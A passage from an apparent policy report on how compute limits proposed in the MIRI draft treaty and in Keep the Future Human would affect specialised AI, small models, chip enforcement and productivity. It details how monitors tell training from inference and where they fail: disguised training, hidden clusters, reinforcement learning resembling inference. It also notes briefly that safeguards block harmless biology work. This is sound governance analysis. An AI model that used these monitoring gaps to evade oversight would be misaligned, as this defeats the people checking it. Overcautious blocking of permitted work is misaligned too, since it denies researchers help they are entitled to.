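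Recommendation systems vary the most. *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, a 2024 paper from Meta, reports scaling recommendation models up to roughly the computation of GPT-3, about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. An online shop could retrain its recommender freely, but the largest social networks might need approval to retrain theirs.

Counting all training on the same weights as one run is also a problem for recommenders, because they train continually on new clicks. A recommender that used 10²¹ FLOP a day would need approval after ten days, and an existing model training at that rate would reach the legal limit on post-training after a hundred days. Drafters could avoid this by adding up runs only for models without a fixed range of tasks.

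Specialised models are growing too. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for the largest specialised protein models has recently risen about 2.2-fold a year, though the plausible range is 1.1 to 7.4. At 2.2-fold, a model that takes 4 × 10²¹ FLOP to train today would have a successor above 10²² FLOP in a little over a year and above 10²⁴ in about seven years. A halt meant to last decades would therefore need exemptions for systems that are now far below the limit.

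Running these systems takes very little compute. *Small models, big threats* estimates that screening a working day's email for targeted fraud in an organisation of 1,000 people takes 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FLOP, which a single H100 can do in about a second. Predicting the structures of 559 proteins with AlphaFold takes up to 10¹⁸ FLOP, or about a quarter of an hour on the same chip at full speed. Inspectors who monitor only large clusters would not detect either use.

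### Products that run on a general-purpose model

The small numbers apply only if the product runs on a small model. Many products that look specialised now send their work to a general-purpose model, and whether they are permitted then depends mostly on the answer to the fifth question.

Medical note-taking software, for example, can depend on a general-purpose model. In March 2023 Nuance, a Microsoft company that sells dictation software to hospitals, announced DAX Express, which used GPT-4 to draft the doctor's notes from a consultation. The doctor sees a medical product with a single job, but the model that writes the notes could also write a sonnet or a computer program. A hospital can keep such a product only as long as someone is allowed to run the model behind it.

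Intercom's customer service product, Fin, answers questions using a company's own help pages. It started on GPT-4 in 2023, and in 2024 Intercom moved it to Anthropic's Claude. A product like this can keep running without any particular model, as long as some model of similar quality remains legal.

Translation falls into both categories. Google used PaLM 2, its general-purpose model at the time, to add 110 languages to Google Translate in 2024. Its German competitor DeepL trains its own language models specifically for translation. A restriction could therefore freeze Google Translate while leaving DeepL free to improve, though most users would have trouble saying how the two services differ.

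How quickly a restriction affects a product depends on how the product uses the larger model. A product that calls a hosted model stops working when the host switches that model off. When Claude Fable 5 was offline for 18 days in 2026, any service that could call only that model would have been offline too. A company that has downloaded and adapted an open-weight model can keep using it, but the limit on post-training restricts how far the company can develop the next version. A company that used the large model only to write training examples for a small one no longer needs the large model.

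That last arrangement takes little computation. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens of consultations and finished notes takes about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, well below any proposed limit. The small model would probably handle routine appointments but make more mistakes on unusual ones. A government that expects to restrict large models could give companies a year or two to make this change, which would keep many everyday products available.

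Aguirre's accounting is stricter on adapted models. Under the appendixes to *Keep the Future Human*, a fine-tuned model's total includes all the computation that went into the original. If a hospital added 10²⁰ FLOP of training to a model that had taken 5 × 10²⁵, the result would count as slightly more than 5 × 10²⁵, and the hospital would have to register it. This keeps developers from relabelling a frontier system as a medical one. It also means that two equally good note-taking products could be subject to quite different duties, depending on where their weights came from.

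Some specialised models also depend on earlier models in their own field. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* surveys 1,196 models released since September 2024 and finds that about one in five adapts an earlier model. The most common base is ESM-2, a family of protein language models, with 58 models built on it. *ProtModernBERT* (2026) estimates that one of the smaller ESM-2 models took only about 10²¹ FLOP to train. Researchers who rely on a base of that size could train a replacement without permission, but nobody could do that for the model behind a chat assistant.

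An official can't tell from the outside which model a product uses or whether the applicant holds a copy of it, so applicants for a carve-out should disclose both. Otherwise a carve-out for medical technology might protect a frontier system because a hospital product calls it.

### Cars and robots

Older driving software had separate, specialised parts for recognising objects, predicting what they would do, and planning a route between them. The recognition part needs little computation. *Small models, big threats* estimates that four hours of object detection in a vehicle takes 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷ FLOP, less than a hundredth of what an H100 could do in that time.

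Self-driving car companies have also begun to use general-purpose models. In 2024 Waymo, which runs robotaxis in several American cities, published EMMA, a research model adapted from Google's Gemini that turned camera images directly into driving plans. In December 2025 Waymo described a newer driving model with a component, trained using Gemini, that helps interpret rare and confusing scenes. Waymo distils its large models into smaller ones for use in the cars.

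A Waymo car would therefore keep driving if Gemini became unavailable, because the car does not call Gemini while on the road, but its next generation might be harder to build. Under the MIRI draft, Waymo could adapt an existing version of Gemini only within the limit on post-training, unless it obtained a carve-out. The draft names self-driving vehicles as a candidate for one, but Scher and colleagues probably pictured a system more clearly separate from general models. Drafters now have to decide whether a driving carve-out covers only training on driving data or also the general model underneath.

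Robot arms are also increasingly built on general AI models. Google DeepMind built Gemini Robotics (2025) on Gemini 2.0 so that a robot could follow spoken instructions and handle objects it had not seen before. Physical Intelligence, an American start-up, built its first robot model on a small open-weight model from Google with about 3 billion parameters. These general models supply knowledge of what a mug or a zip is, which would take far too long to collect from robots alone.

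Most warehouse robots don't need that knowledge, because they carry shelves along marked routes. In 2025 Amazon introduced DeepFleet, a model it trained on records of its warehouse robots' movements to coordinate their traffic. Amazon calls it a foundation model, a term people usually use for general-purpose systems, but it only directs robot traffic. A restriction based on that label would cover DeepFleet unnecessarily.

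### The twelve applications

Working versions of all twelve applications in the table exist, so the first question has the same answer for each. People could keep using these versions under an existing-model exemption. The table shows what would happen to their successors. "Specific hazard" means an ability that could contribute to mass harm, so road accidents and wrong diagnoses do not count.

| Application | Successor's training compute (FLOP) | Fixed tasks? | Acts alone? | Depends on a larger general model? | Specific hazard? | Successor under MIRI's limits |
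|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam and fraud filters | Up to about 3 × 10²⁰ | Yes | Yes | Rarely | No | Free |
| Recommendation | 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²³ | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | No | Free; the largest need approval |
| Speech recognition | 10²¹ to 10²² | Yes | No | Sometimes | No | Free or needs approval |
| Translation | 10¹⁹ to 3 × 10²² if dedicated | If dedicated | No | Often | No | Free or needs approval if dedicated; otherwise follows the general model |
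| Medical imaging | Probably around 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ | Yes | Rarely | Sometimes, for written reports | No | Free |
| Weather models | About 10²² | Yes | No | No | No | Probably needs approval |
| Protein structure prediction | 10²⁰ to 10²² | Yes | No | No | Limited | Free, with a hazard check |
| Robotaxis | Unpublished | Yes | Yes | Increasingly, in training | No | Probably needs a carve-out |
| Warehouse robots | Mostly unpublished | Mostly | Yes | Robot arms increasingly | No | Free or needs approval |
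| Chat assistants | 10²⁵ or more | No | Mostly not | They are the general model | Yes, in the strongest | Illegal at present scale |
| Coding assistants | 10²⁵ or more | No | Increasingly | Yes | Cyberattack | Follows the general model |
| Autonomous agents | 10²⁵ or more | No | Yes | Yes | Cyberattack, among others | Follows the general model |

A coding assistant that writes and runs programs has no fixed range of tasks, because a program can do almost anything a computer can. A company could probably train a smaller model within MIRI's limit to suggest the next few lines of code, as assistants did in 2021. Many programmers would find it useful, but it would not replace a tool that edits a whole project.

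Aguirre's compute cap of 10²⁷ FLOP would leave every specialised application in the table alone, so his tiers would do most of the work.

### Specialised systems that are dangerous

A system with a fixed range of tasks is predictable, but one of those tasks may be harmful. *Keep the Future Human* compares a chainsaw with a pet tiger. Unlike the tiger, the chainsaw is a tool with no plans of its own, but it is still dangerous.

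The best-known warning comes from drug discovery. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and Invernizzi, 2022) describes an exercise at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, whose software normally proposes new medicines. While preparing a talk on how others might misuse its technology, the company used the software to generate about 40,000 toxic molecules, some of them known chemical weapons. The exercise produced only a list, and nobody made any of the molecules. It took less than six hours on a 2015 Mac, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*. A compute limit low enough to cover this use would cover nearly every computer in the world.

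The remedies therefore have to come from elsewhere. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) reports that Urbina and colleagues suggested developers offer such models through a controlled interface and release code and data only on request. They also wanted a hotline for reporting misuse and better ethical training for science students. They thought that companies that make chemicals to order were poorly regulated. Tighter checks on those companies would make a dangerous design harder to turn into a substance without restricting drug-discovery software.

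Biological sequence models raise a similar problem on a larger scale. They learn from DNA or protein sequences much as a chatbot learns from text. *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (Brixi, Durrant and colleagues) presents a model trained on 9.3 trillion tokens of DNA, which can predict whether a mutation is harmful and generate new sequences as long as a small bacterial genome. The paper estimates the model's training compute at 2.25 × 10²⁴ FLOP, compared with 1.07 × 10²⁴ for ESM3 and 6 × 10²³ for xTrimo, which are both protein models.

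Without a carve-out, MIRI's limit would therefore prohibit retraining Evo 2 or ESM3 from scratch, while a model like xTrimo would need approval. By the standard formula, the smaller Evo 2, with about 7 billion parameters, took around 10²³ FLOP to train and would also need approval. All of these models are well below the 10²⁵ FLOP at which the EU's stricter duties begin.

It is debatable whether Evo 2 is specialised. It works only with DNA, but within biology it does many tasks it wasn't individually trained for, which is part of Aguirre's definition of strong generality. In Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code*, Dave Burke, the institute's chief technology officer, loosely compares it to the core of an operating system on which others can build applications. An official applying the third question would have to decide whether to judge Evo 2 by its breadth of subject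 or its breadth of task. Breadth of task is the better guide because it determines how many uses the official would have to foresee.

Evo 2's developers addressed the hazard by leaving out of its training data the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes people, animals and plants. In later tests, the model's predictions did not correlate with how well altered proteins from human viruses worked, and when testers tried to get it to generate such proteins, the results were effectively random. Brixi and colleagues warn that further training for a particular task might get around this protection. They also published the weights, so nobody can supervise what others do with their copies. The exclusion therefore helps prevent casual misuse but would do much less to stop a capable team.

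Few other developers take even this precaution. In Epoch AI's survey, 3.2% of biology models have any documented safeguard, or 1.4% excluding frontier language models. Epoch AI checked each reported safeguard by hand, but the survey would miss undocumented precautions. Many of the models could never hurt anyone, so well under 100% need safeguards. Universities build most of the models, often on small budgets, and a licensing system designed for OpenAI would suit them badly.

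President Biden's 2023 order set a separate reporting threshold for biology. Developers had to report models trained mainly on biological sequence data if training used more than 10²³ operations, a thousandth of the threshold for other models. One model, xTrimoPGLM-100B, already exceeded the threshold by a factor of six, according to Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*. Evo 2 exceeded it about 22-fold, but President Trump had revoked the order by the time Evo 2 appeared in February 2025.

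Nothing equivalent has replaced it. The state laws in California and New York set their thresholds at 10²⁶ operations, with no lower threshold for biology. Federal attention has shifted to laboratories. The July 2025 AI Action Plan called for federally funded institutions to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders and customers. Screening has the advantage of working regardless of which model, if any, produced a design.

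A revived biological limit would also have to rely on more than FLOP. Epoch AI thinks that data, rather than computation, mainly limits what biological models can do. Leaving one group of viruses out of Evo 2's training data removed a whole set of skills. Regulators could therefore ask what data a biological model was trained on as well as how large it is. However, *The time window before biological AI spreads* points out that outsiders cannot easily evaluate what a model has gained from private or state-controlled data.

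General-purpose systems also pose this hazard. SecureBio, which tracks AI abilities relevant to biological security, finds that frontier general models have outscored human experts on its biology tests. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) reports that general coding agents such as Claude Code also make specialised tools easier to use, letting researchers run biological design software by describing what they want, though the researchers interviewed said that safeguards often block harmless work. If a law restricted these agents, biologists would keep their tools but would again need programming skills to use them fully.

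A specialised system can therefore be trusted to stay within its field. An AlphaFold successor will not start breaking into computer networks, however good it gets, and a regulator can list most of its possible harms in advance. But the field itself may be dangerous, and the system may be large or have a general-purpose model behind it. A law that exempts specialised systems should address each of these possibilities separately.

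### General-purpose models on a laptop

Small general-purpose models are the opposite case, since they can do a wide range of tasks but have modest skill at each. A model with 8 billion parameters stored at four bits each needs only about 4 gigabytes of memory, so an ordinary laptop can run it offline. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in August 2025, runs in 16 gigabytes, and OpenAI reported that it performed about as well on common tests as o3-mini, a hosted model the company released earlier that year.

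By 2026 such models could redraft a letter, summarise a long document, translate between major languages and write short programs. Epoch AI found that the best models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less. If that still holds, the best models a good home computer can run in October 2026 score roughly as well on tests as the frontier models of autumn 2025. Most laptops have less memory, so the models they can run are further behind. Small models also store fewer facts, so they tend to invent answers to obscure questions, and they lose track of long tasks sooner.

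Most proposals leave these models alone, partly because restrictions would be impractical to enforce. Scher and colleagues say that governments cannot feasibly stop people from using weights that are already public. They do not want home computers monitored, and they regard models trained with around 10²² FLOP as harmless so far. *Keep the Future Human* lists small language models among the least problematic kinds of AI because they are general but not very capable or autonomous.

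Being allowed to run a small model does not always mean being allowed to train the next one. Alibaba trained Qwen3-8B, a 2025 model that fits comfortably on a laptop, on about 36 trillion tokens. The standard formula gives 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, above MIRI's limit. Developers put this much computation into small models because it makes them better without making them more expensive to run. Under the draft agreement, people could keep Qwen3-8B indefinitely, but nobody could legally repeat the training run that produced it. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-20b with about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly a tenth of what it used for gpt-oss-120b, so a successor trained with that much computation would be legal with approval.

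The case for leaving small models unrestricted also depends on their staying weak. Aguirre wants strong restrictions on which powerful models developers may publish, because users can usually remove the safety measures once they have the weights. If a model that runs on a laptop in 2029 could seriously help with a cyberattack, officials would have no practical way to withdraw it. They would have to test small general-purpose models for specific hazards before release, even when the training run was too small to need approval.

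## Enforcing the limit while permitted services keep running

A company that serves a chat model to the public already owns most of what it would need to train a new one. In February 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported using an average of about 1,800 chips to serve its V3 and R1 models. At night, when fewer people were chatting, it moved some of the chips to research and training. About 1,800 H100-equivalents could complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the size at which the MIRI draft prohibits training, in about six and a half days.

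Destroying the chips would stop the training, and any country that later broke the agreement would first have to build chip factories, which is slow and conspicuous. But destroying the chips would also end the chat service. Scher and colleagues decided against it because they think inspectors can find out what chips are doing, and keeping everyday AI depends largely on their being right about this.

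### From registration to switch-off

The MIRI draft covers any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if fast links connect them, or if they work together on a task. Three eight-chip H100 servers in one building are over the limit. MIRI compares the limit to the cluster of a well-funded university lab.

The number 16 makes sense once you work out how long a prohibited run would take. Using 8-bit numbers, an H100 has a top speed of about 1,980 trillion operations a second, and Scher and colleagues assume that training achieves half of that, or 990 trillion. Sixteen chips then perform

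16 × 990 × 10¹² ≈ 1.58 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second

At that speed, performing 10²² FLOP, the level that requires approval, takes about 7.3 days. The prohibited level, 10²⁴ FLOP, takes a hundred times as long, or about two years. The assumed speed is optimistic, and with 16-bit numbers both times would roughly double.

Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each country would have to register its covered clusters and bring them into declared facilities. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a bigger facility and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. The register would list every chip's type, location and connections, and governments would update it every 90 days. Moving a chip would require 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval. A broken chip would count as working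 until inspectors certified its destruction.

The deadline may be too tight, since Scher and colleagues acknowledge that some facilities would need to build more capacity first. As an alternative, they suggest that the largest data centres register within ten days and smaller ones follow in stages. This would suit the inspectors' workload better but give governments more time to hide chips.

New chips are easier to track than old ones. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print them. Scher (2025) guesses in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that about three factories make the main processors for all AI chips. Inspectors would follow each chip from the factory to a declared facility, and factories they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Permitted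 services could still replace worn-out hardware. But the Executive Council could cap annual production, so a popular chat service might have to wait for the chips it needed to grow.

Finding the chips that already exist is the weakest part of the plan. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Many of the rest are probably traceable too, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. Satellites can spot most facilities with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents, unless someone deliberately hides them. Smaller facilities are much harder to detect. A hidden facility with 1,000 H100-equivalents could finish a prohibited run in about twelve days, so satellites alone cannot enforce a limit of 16 H100-equivalents.

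The draft therefore also relies on sales records, whistleblowers and challenge inspections, in which a country must open a suspected site within 24 hours. Each country would have to accept up to 20 challenge inspections a year. The Executive Council must approve every inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could block one on its own territory. Both countries would keep using their intelligence agencies to watch each other.

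Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to verify what the chips are doing. If they can't, the operator must switch the chips off, and inspectors must keep checking that the chips stay off. This last resort makes the system robust, because inspectors can confirm that chips are off much more easily than they can confirm what a calculation is for. But every weakness in verification then reduces the amount of everyday AI that can keep running.

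### Telling inference from training

Chips that train a model together have to keep sharing weight adjustments, but during inference, separate groups of chips have little to exchange. Most verification methods involve looking for signs of this difference.

In the simplest check, the operator declares what its chips did, and the verifier picks some of the records at random and repeats the work on its own computers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) includes this partial re-running among its proposed checks. One difficulty was that even an honest operator's results might not exactly match the verifier's, because computers round their results and small differences in the order of operations can change the last digits.

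*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) largely removes this difficulty for NVIDIA systems. It finds that a verifier can reproduce the output exactly, without slowing the service, if the operator avoids one class of operations and records certain details, including the exact weights and how many requests the chip was handling at once. The chance of catching at least one false record is

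P = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

where p is the share of records that are false and k is the number the verifier checks. If 1% are false, checking 300 records gives a 95% chance of catching one, and checking 460 gives 99%. These numbers are the same whether the company answers a million questions a day or a billion, so tens to hundreds of ordinary processors are enough for a service of any size.

Re-running can only check work the operator has declared. To find undeclared work, the verifier needs measurements from outside the chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes fingerprinting all the data that enters or leaves a cluster, though it does not address whether the declared work is legal.

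Power use is another outside signal. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) describes recordings of the power drawn by one NVIDIA H200 chip as it ran 17 language models and 25 other kinds of program. From five seconds of data, the paper's method could distinguish training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy, even for models new to it. Accuracy was less consistent when the operator tried to disguise training.

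*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested a stricter approach. Its monitor learned the electrical pattern of permitted work and flagged everything else, rather than learning to recognize training. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden within declared inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, if every chip in a service the size of DeepSeek's had such a monitor, inspectors would get about 200 false alarms an hour. The test used a single chip and a very small model. It also depended on honest and complete recordings of permitted work. Otherwise, the monitor can miss training, so inspectors would have to supervise the recording and regularly test the monitor.

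A third approach makes large-scale training impractical. If the cables between groups of chips are slow, each group can still run a model that answers questions, but the groups cannot share weight adjustments fast enough to train a large model together. Scher says researchers still have to decide how big the groups and how slow the cables should be. Better methods of training over slow connections would weaken this approach, which is one reason the MIRI draft restricts research on them.

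| Method | State in 2025 | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras | Routine at nuclear sites; not yet in use for AI agreements | Still the basis of the MIRI draft |
| Re-running samples | Proposed, with doubts about exact matching | Exact matching works on NVIDIA systems that meet certain conditions |
| Power measurements | Proposed | Successful in laboratory tests on single chips |
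| Network measurements | Proposed | Published design for fingerprinting a whole cluster's traffic |
| Slow links between chips | Plausible, with the main details undecided | Still depends on progress in training over slow links |
| Controls inside the chip | Two to five years from being secure against a state | Simpler checks possible sooner |

In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) examine simpler ways to verify where exported chips are, who uses them and for what. They think governments could put these methods in place in about a year. The paper is about American export controls, but they expect the same methods to help with international agreements.

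Reinforcement learning, a common form of post-training, makes inference and training harder to tell apart. To improve a model's mathematics, for example, developers have it write many solutions to each problem and use a program to score them. They then adjust the weights to make high-scoring solutions more likely. Writing the solutions is ordinary inference and can take most of the computation, so much of the time the cluster looks like a busy chat service. Kimpson's recordings did not include this kind of training.

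Inspectors can still check whether a model's weights change, since a frozen chat model keeps the same weights while reinforcement learning keeps changing them. Re-running samples with the registered weights should reveal a change, and weight updates are also especially recognisable in power measurements. Inspectors would need to see the whole system to know how the model's answers were used. The MIRI draft counts reinforcement learning as training, but drafters should state that the computation spent writing solutions counts too. If that computation made up four-fifths of the total and did not count, the effective limit on post-training would be five times higher.

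### Licences built into chips

Aguirre would build much of the enforcement into the chips. Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI* points out that modern phones already block unapproved operating systems and can be made unusable if stolen. AI chips with similar features could confirm their location, connect only to chips on an approved list, or prove which code and data went into a model. They could also run on a metered licence, which permits a certain amount of computation. Once that amount is used up, the chips would stop until the regulator renewed the licence.

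This monitoring would be much less intrusive than having foreign inspectors on site. Regulators would receive technical readings but would have no access to the model or its users' data, and anyone could examine the monitoring software. Companies would have to report systems that run faster than 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, which takes about 1,000 H100s, so most universities and hospitals would have nothing to report.

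Keep the Future Human says that the relevant chips already have the hardware for a first version. Scher and colleagues are more cautious, citing a 2024 estimate that controls able to withstand a state secretly trying to defeat them would take two to five years to develop. They knew of no significant progress since. Less secure versions might take only months. They also argue that remote controls cannot be relied on while nobody knows where the chips are. These views are compatible if governments use licensing first to police honest companies, and use inspectors between governments that distrust each other.

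Metered licences could also shut down permitted services by accident. If the licensing system broke down or an official missed a renewal, a hospital's software could stop even though nobody had broken a rule. Licences for essential services should therefore last for weeks and include a grace period, although this would also delay the shutdown of a dangerous system.

### A hospital, a university and a chat company

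Nobody has run such a system, so the costs for permitted users have to be worked out from the rules in the MIRI draft.

A hospital that runs an imaging model on a single eight-chip server is below the cluster limit, so it does not have to register, and inspectors do not see its patients' scans. A retraining run of 10¹⁹ FLOP would take one H100 less than three hours. The hospital could do this every week for a year at almost no cost and without waiting for approval, because the total would be only about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, far below the level that requires approval.

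A hospital would have to register its chips if its radiology, pathology and genetics departments each bought an eight-chip server for the same building, because it would then have 24 chips in one place. To re-run samples of the hospital's work, inspectors would need real scans, or at least a computer in the hospital that could repeat the work and report only whether the results matched. A hospital administrator would probably prefer to rent extra capacity from a cloud company and let that company deal with the inspectors.

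A university with 64 H100s has four times the limit. The chips would have cost about $2 million at 2025 prices, and the university would have to register them within 120 days. It would probably also have to move them, since posting inspectors permanently in a campus server room makes little sense for so few chips. The eight servers holding the chips draw about 80 kilowatts. At roughly $200 per kilowatt a month, a plausible American price for data-centre space, housing them would cost the university nearly $200,000 a year before electricity. It could also lose days or weeks of computing during the move.

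Most of the university's research could then continue as before. Training a language model with 1 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens would take the full cluster about 26 hours and need no approval. Training one with 7 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens would take 15 days and need approval, so the university would have to show its code and data to American and Chinese inspectors. The draft sets no deadline for their answer, which could be a serious problem for a doctoral student with three years of funding. A group that had invented a new training method could not test it at this size until the technical body whitelisted it. Delays and the loss of confidentiality would therefore hurt the university more than the financial cost.

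The company that serves an older chat model to millions of people would be monitored most closely. Suppose it has 1,800 chips, like DeepSeek in 2025. It could keep them in its own data centre, but would have to accept inspectors, cameras and power meters, declare all its work, and keep enough records for verifiers to re-run samples of that work. It could no longer use idle chips for large training runs at night. At a rental price of $2 an hour each, the chips cost about $32 million a year, while a hundred ordinary processors for re-running samples would probably cost well under $1 million.

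The risk of an interruption matters more. If inspectors could not interpret their measurements and ordered the company to switch off for a week, the company would waste about $600,000 worth of chip time and might lose customers permanently. Verification would also reduce users' privacy. The verifier needs the original prompt to re-run a conversation exactly, so the company would have to keep prompts it might otherwise delete, and the sample could include private text such as a letter to a landlord. The verifier could re-run conversations on a sealed machine that reports only whether the results match, and a law that promised to preserve everyday AI should probably require this.

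### What nobody can recall

A halt could not take back open-weight models that people have already downloaded. Anyone with a copy of Kimi K2.6 or a small laptop model would keep it, whatever happened to the companies that sell chat services. For ordinary users, this is a more reliable guarantee than any exemption for existing models, which a later government could withdraw. Scher and colleagues think governments can still prevent large modifications to downloaded models, because these require a lot of computation.

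A mistaken decision to publish a model's weights also cannot be reversed. Enforcement no longer works after publication, so a restriction that covered training and hosted services but did not cover publication would miss the last point at which the limit could be enforced.

Consumer hardware is much less of a concern for now, because it is too slow for enforcement to require monitoring gaming PCs. According to MIRI, an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer hardware. On the same assumptions as before, one home computer would need about one to three years to perform 10²² FLOP, and at least 96 years to reach 10²⁴.

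Better training methods would change this. If the computation needed for a given capability kept falling to a third each year, in five years a home computer could train a model as capable as one at today's prohibited size in five to sixteen months. The draft's research rules are meant to prevent that.

### The comparison with nuclear power

Nuclear safeguards show that a government can allow a useful technology and still check that nobody turns it into a weapon. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons may run power reactors if they accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Scher and colleagues report that the IAEA monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities, with over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. They want a similar system for data centres, in which countries may keep using AI chips as long as inspectors can verify how the chips are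 used.

However, nuclear inspectors have more time than AI inspectors would. Power reactors normally use uranium enriched to 5% or less, and a country that wanted a bomb would have to enrich it much further. The IAEA therefore aims to detect a diversion of this fuel within about a year. For unused plutonium, it aims to do so within a month. A data centre with 10,000 H100s could complete a prohibited training run in 28 hours, so AI would need continuous monitoring rather than the occasional inspections that are enough for much of the nuclear industry.

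Uranium is also easier to account for than model weights. An inspector can detect missing uranium by comparing the records with the stock, but copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so the same check would not reveal it.

Scher himself describes other differences. Governments own nuclear weapons, while private companies build most AI and stand to lose enormous sums from a halt. Nearly everyone agrees that nuclear weapons are dangerous, but many people do not yet think AI is. The most useful AI systems also tend to be the most dangerous, whereas a nuclear power station is fairly easy to tell apart from a bomb.

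An AI agreement might be easier to keep than a nuclear one, because a superintelligence that nobody could control would threaten even the country that built it, while a bomb gives its builder power over rivals. This would discourage cheating only among governments that believed the warning. Everyone recognises the danger of nuclear weapons, yet India, Pakistan and Israel built them without ever signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea left the treaty and built them too.

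### Surveillance, abuse of power and countries that stay out

Aguirre argues that compute limits do not require mass surveillance, since regulators need only technical readings from a few large companies. This is convincing for a limit as high as his. The MIRI draft applies to much smaller clusters, and it also restricts research, which technical readings cannot detect. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers running automated classifiers on all user prompts and model responses to find people using a model for forbidden research. Because inference takes relatively few chips, this monitoring would give high confidence only if it covered virtually every relevant cluster.

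Many AI companies already scan conversations for signs of weapons research. But under an agreement, governments might learn about suspicious conversations, and a false alarm could lead to a police visit instead of a blocked answer. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by requiring scans only for models strong enough to do the forbidden research. People who use an older, weaker model to redraft letters would then keep their privacy, which is another argument for setting the cut-off date in the past.

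Governments could also abuse the new powers. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that centralised chips, monitored training and records of where researchers work could all help an authoritarian state. They argue that the alternative is worse, because a handful of people might end up controlling a superintelligence, and they propose narrow legal powers, transparency and control by several countries. This argument depends on believing that superintelligence is likely without a halt. Someone who doubts that will mainly see the risk from the new powers, which could include disabling chips remotely. The draft would give that power to the Executive Council, where the United States and China must agree, so neither could lawfully switch off the other's data centres alone. A smaller member country could not veto the shutdown of its own data centres.

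The last objection is that countries outside the agreement could keep developing advanced AI. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States and China stopped, the next country would catch up in a couple of years. MIRI replies that an agreement can work without every country, because a coalition that controls advanced chips, factories and cloud services could detect and deter dangerous projects elsewhere. Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips to non-members, and could escalate to sanctions or, as a last resort, cyber or military attacks on facilities developing superintelligence.

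The ban on sales would also affect ordinary users in those countries. A hospital there could keep using the chips it had but would struggle to replace them. It could still rent monitored chips in a member country, unless the coalition cut off remote access too. Scher and colleagues leave that option open.

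## Estimating the economic value that would remain

Suppose a halt began tomorrow, and today's general-purpose assistants stayed available but never became more capable. People would keep finding uses for them, and companies that have barely started using AI would catch up with heavy users. The remaining economic value is what the assistants would then be worth each year, compared with having none. Some of that value would be lost as the models' knowledge went out of date, though search tools can make up for much of the loss.

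Someone who uses an AI assistant to redraft a letter to her landlord in ten minutes instead of thirty saves twenty minutes. This raises economic output if she spends the time on paid work but not if she spends it in the garden, though she is better off either way. Time saved is therefore not a measure of output. Consumer surplus, which is what the assistant is worth to her minus what she pays for it, includes her benefit in both cases. Economists estimate it by asking how much money she would want in exchange for going without the assistant. Adding consumer surplus to output would count some of the benefit twice.

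### Experiments with models that are now old

Experiments on AI usually test models that are out of date by the time the results are published, which is an advantage for this estimate. If a weak model helped people with their work, the stronger models still available under a halt should help at least as much with the same work.

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, followed 5,172 customer-support agents who answered small businesses' software questions by chat. About 1,600 received an AI assistant, mostly in autumn 2020 and the following winter. Agents got it at different times, so the researchers could compare those who had it with colleagues who were still waiting. The assistant suggested replies, and the agents used a little over a third of them. On average, agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour. The least skilled fifth improved by 36%.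 The most skilled got no faster overall, and the quality of their work fell slightly.

That assistant ran on a then-recent version of OpenAI's GPT, probably GPT-3 or something close to it. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, less than a third of the MIRI draft's limit for new models. Even without an exemption for existing models, a developer could get approval to train another model of that size.

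A more recent field experiment at the Chinese retailer Alibaba was less encouraging. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports that AI improved how agents dealt with customers but not how well they resolved the underlying problems, and that it disrupted the work of the best agents. The American support sessions were technical and averaged 40 minutes, which may have given an assistant more opportunity to help.

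The best-known evidence on writing comes from early 2023. In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang gave 453 professionals, such as marketers and managers, short writing tasks typical of their jobs. Half of them could use ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. The ChatGPT group finished in 40% less time, and experienced professionals who did not know who had used ChatGPT graded the group's work 18% higher. A third of the group said they had submitted ChatGPT's first answer unedited, and editing did not raise the others' grades.

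The tasks suited ChatGPT because they needed clear, fairly generic prose and no knowledge of a particular company or customer, so Noy and Zhang expect the direct gains in real jobs to be somewhat lower. But two months later, 42% of the people who had tried ChatGPT during the experiment were using it at work, compared with 27% of the others. Small modern models now outscore the original GPT-4, which was stronger than the GPT-3.5 used in the experiment, so a halt would leave people with much better tools for this kind of writing than the participants had.

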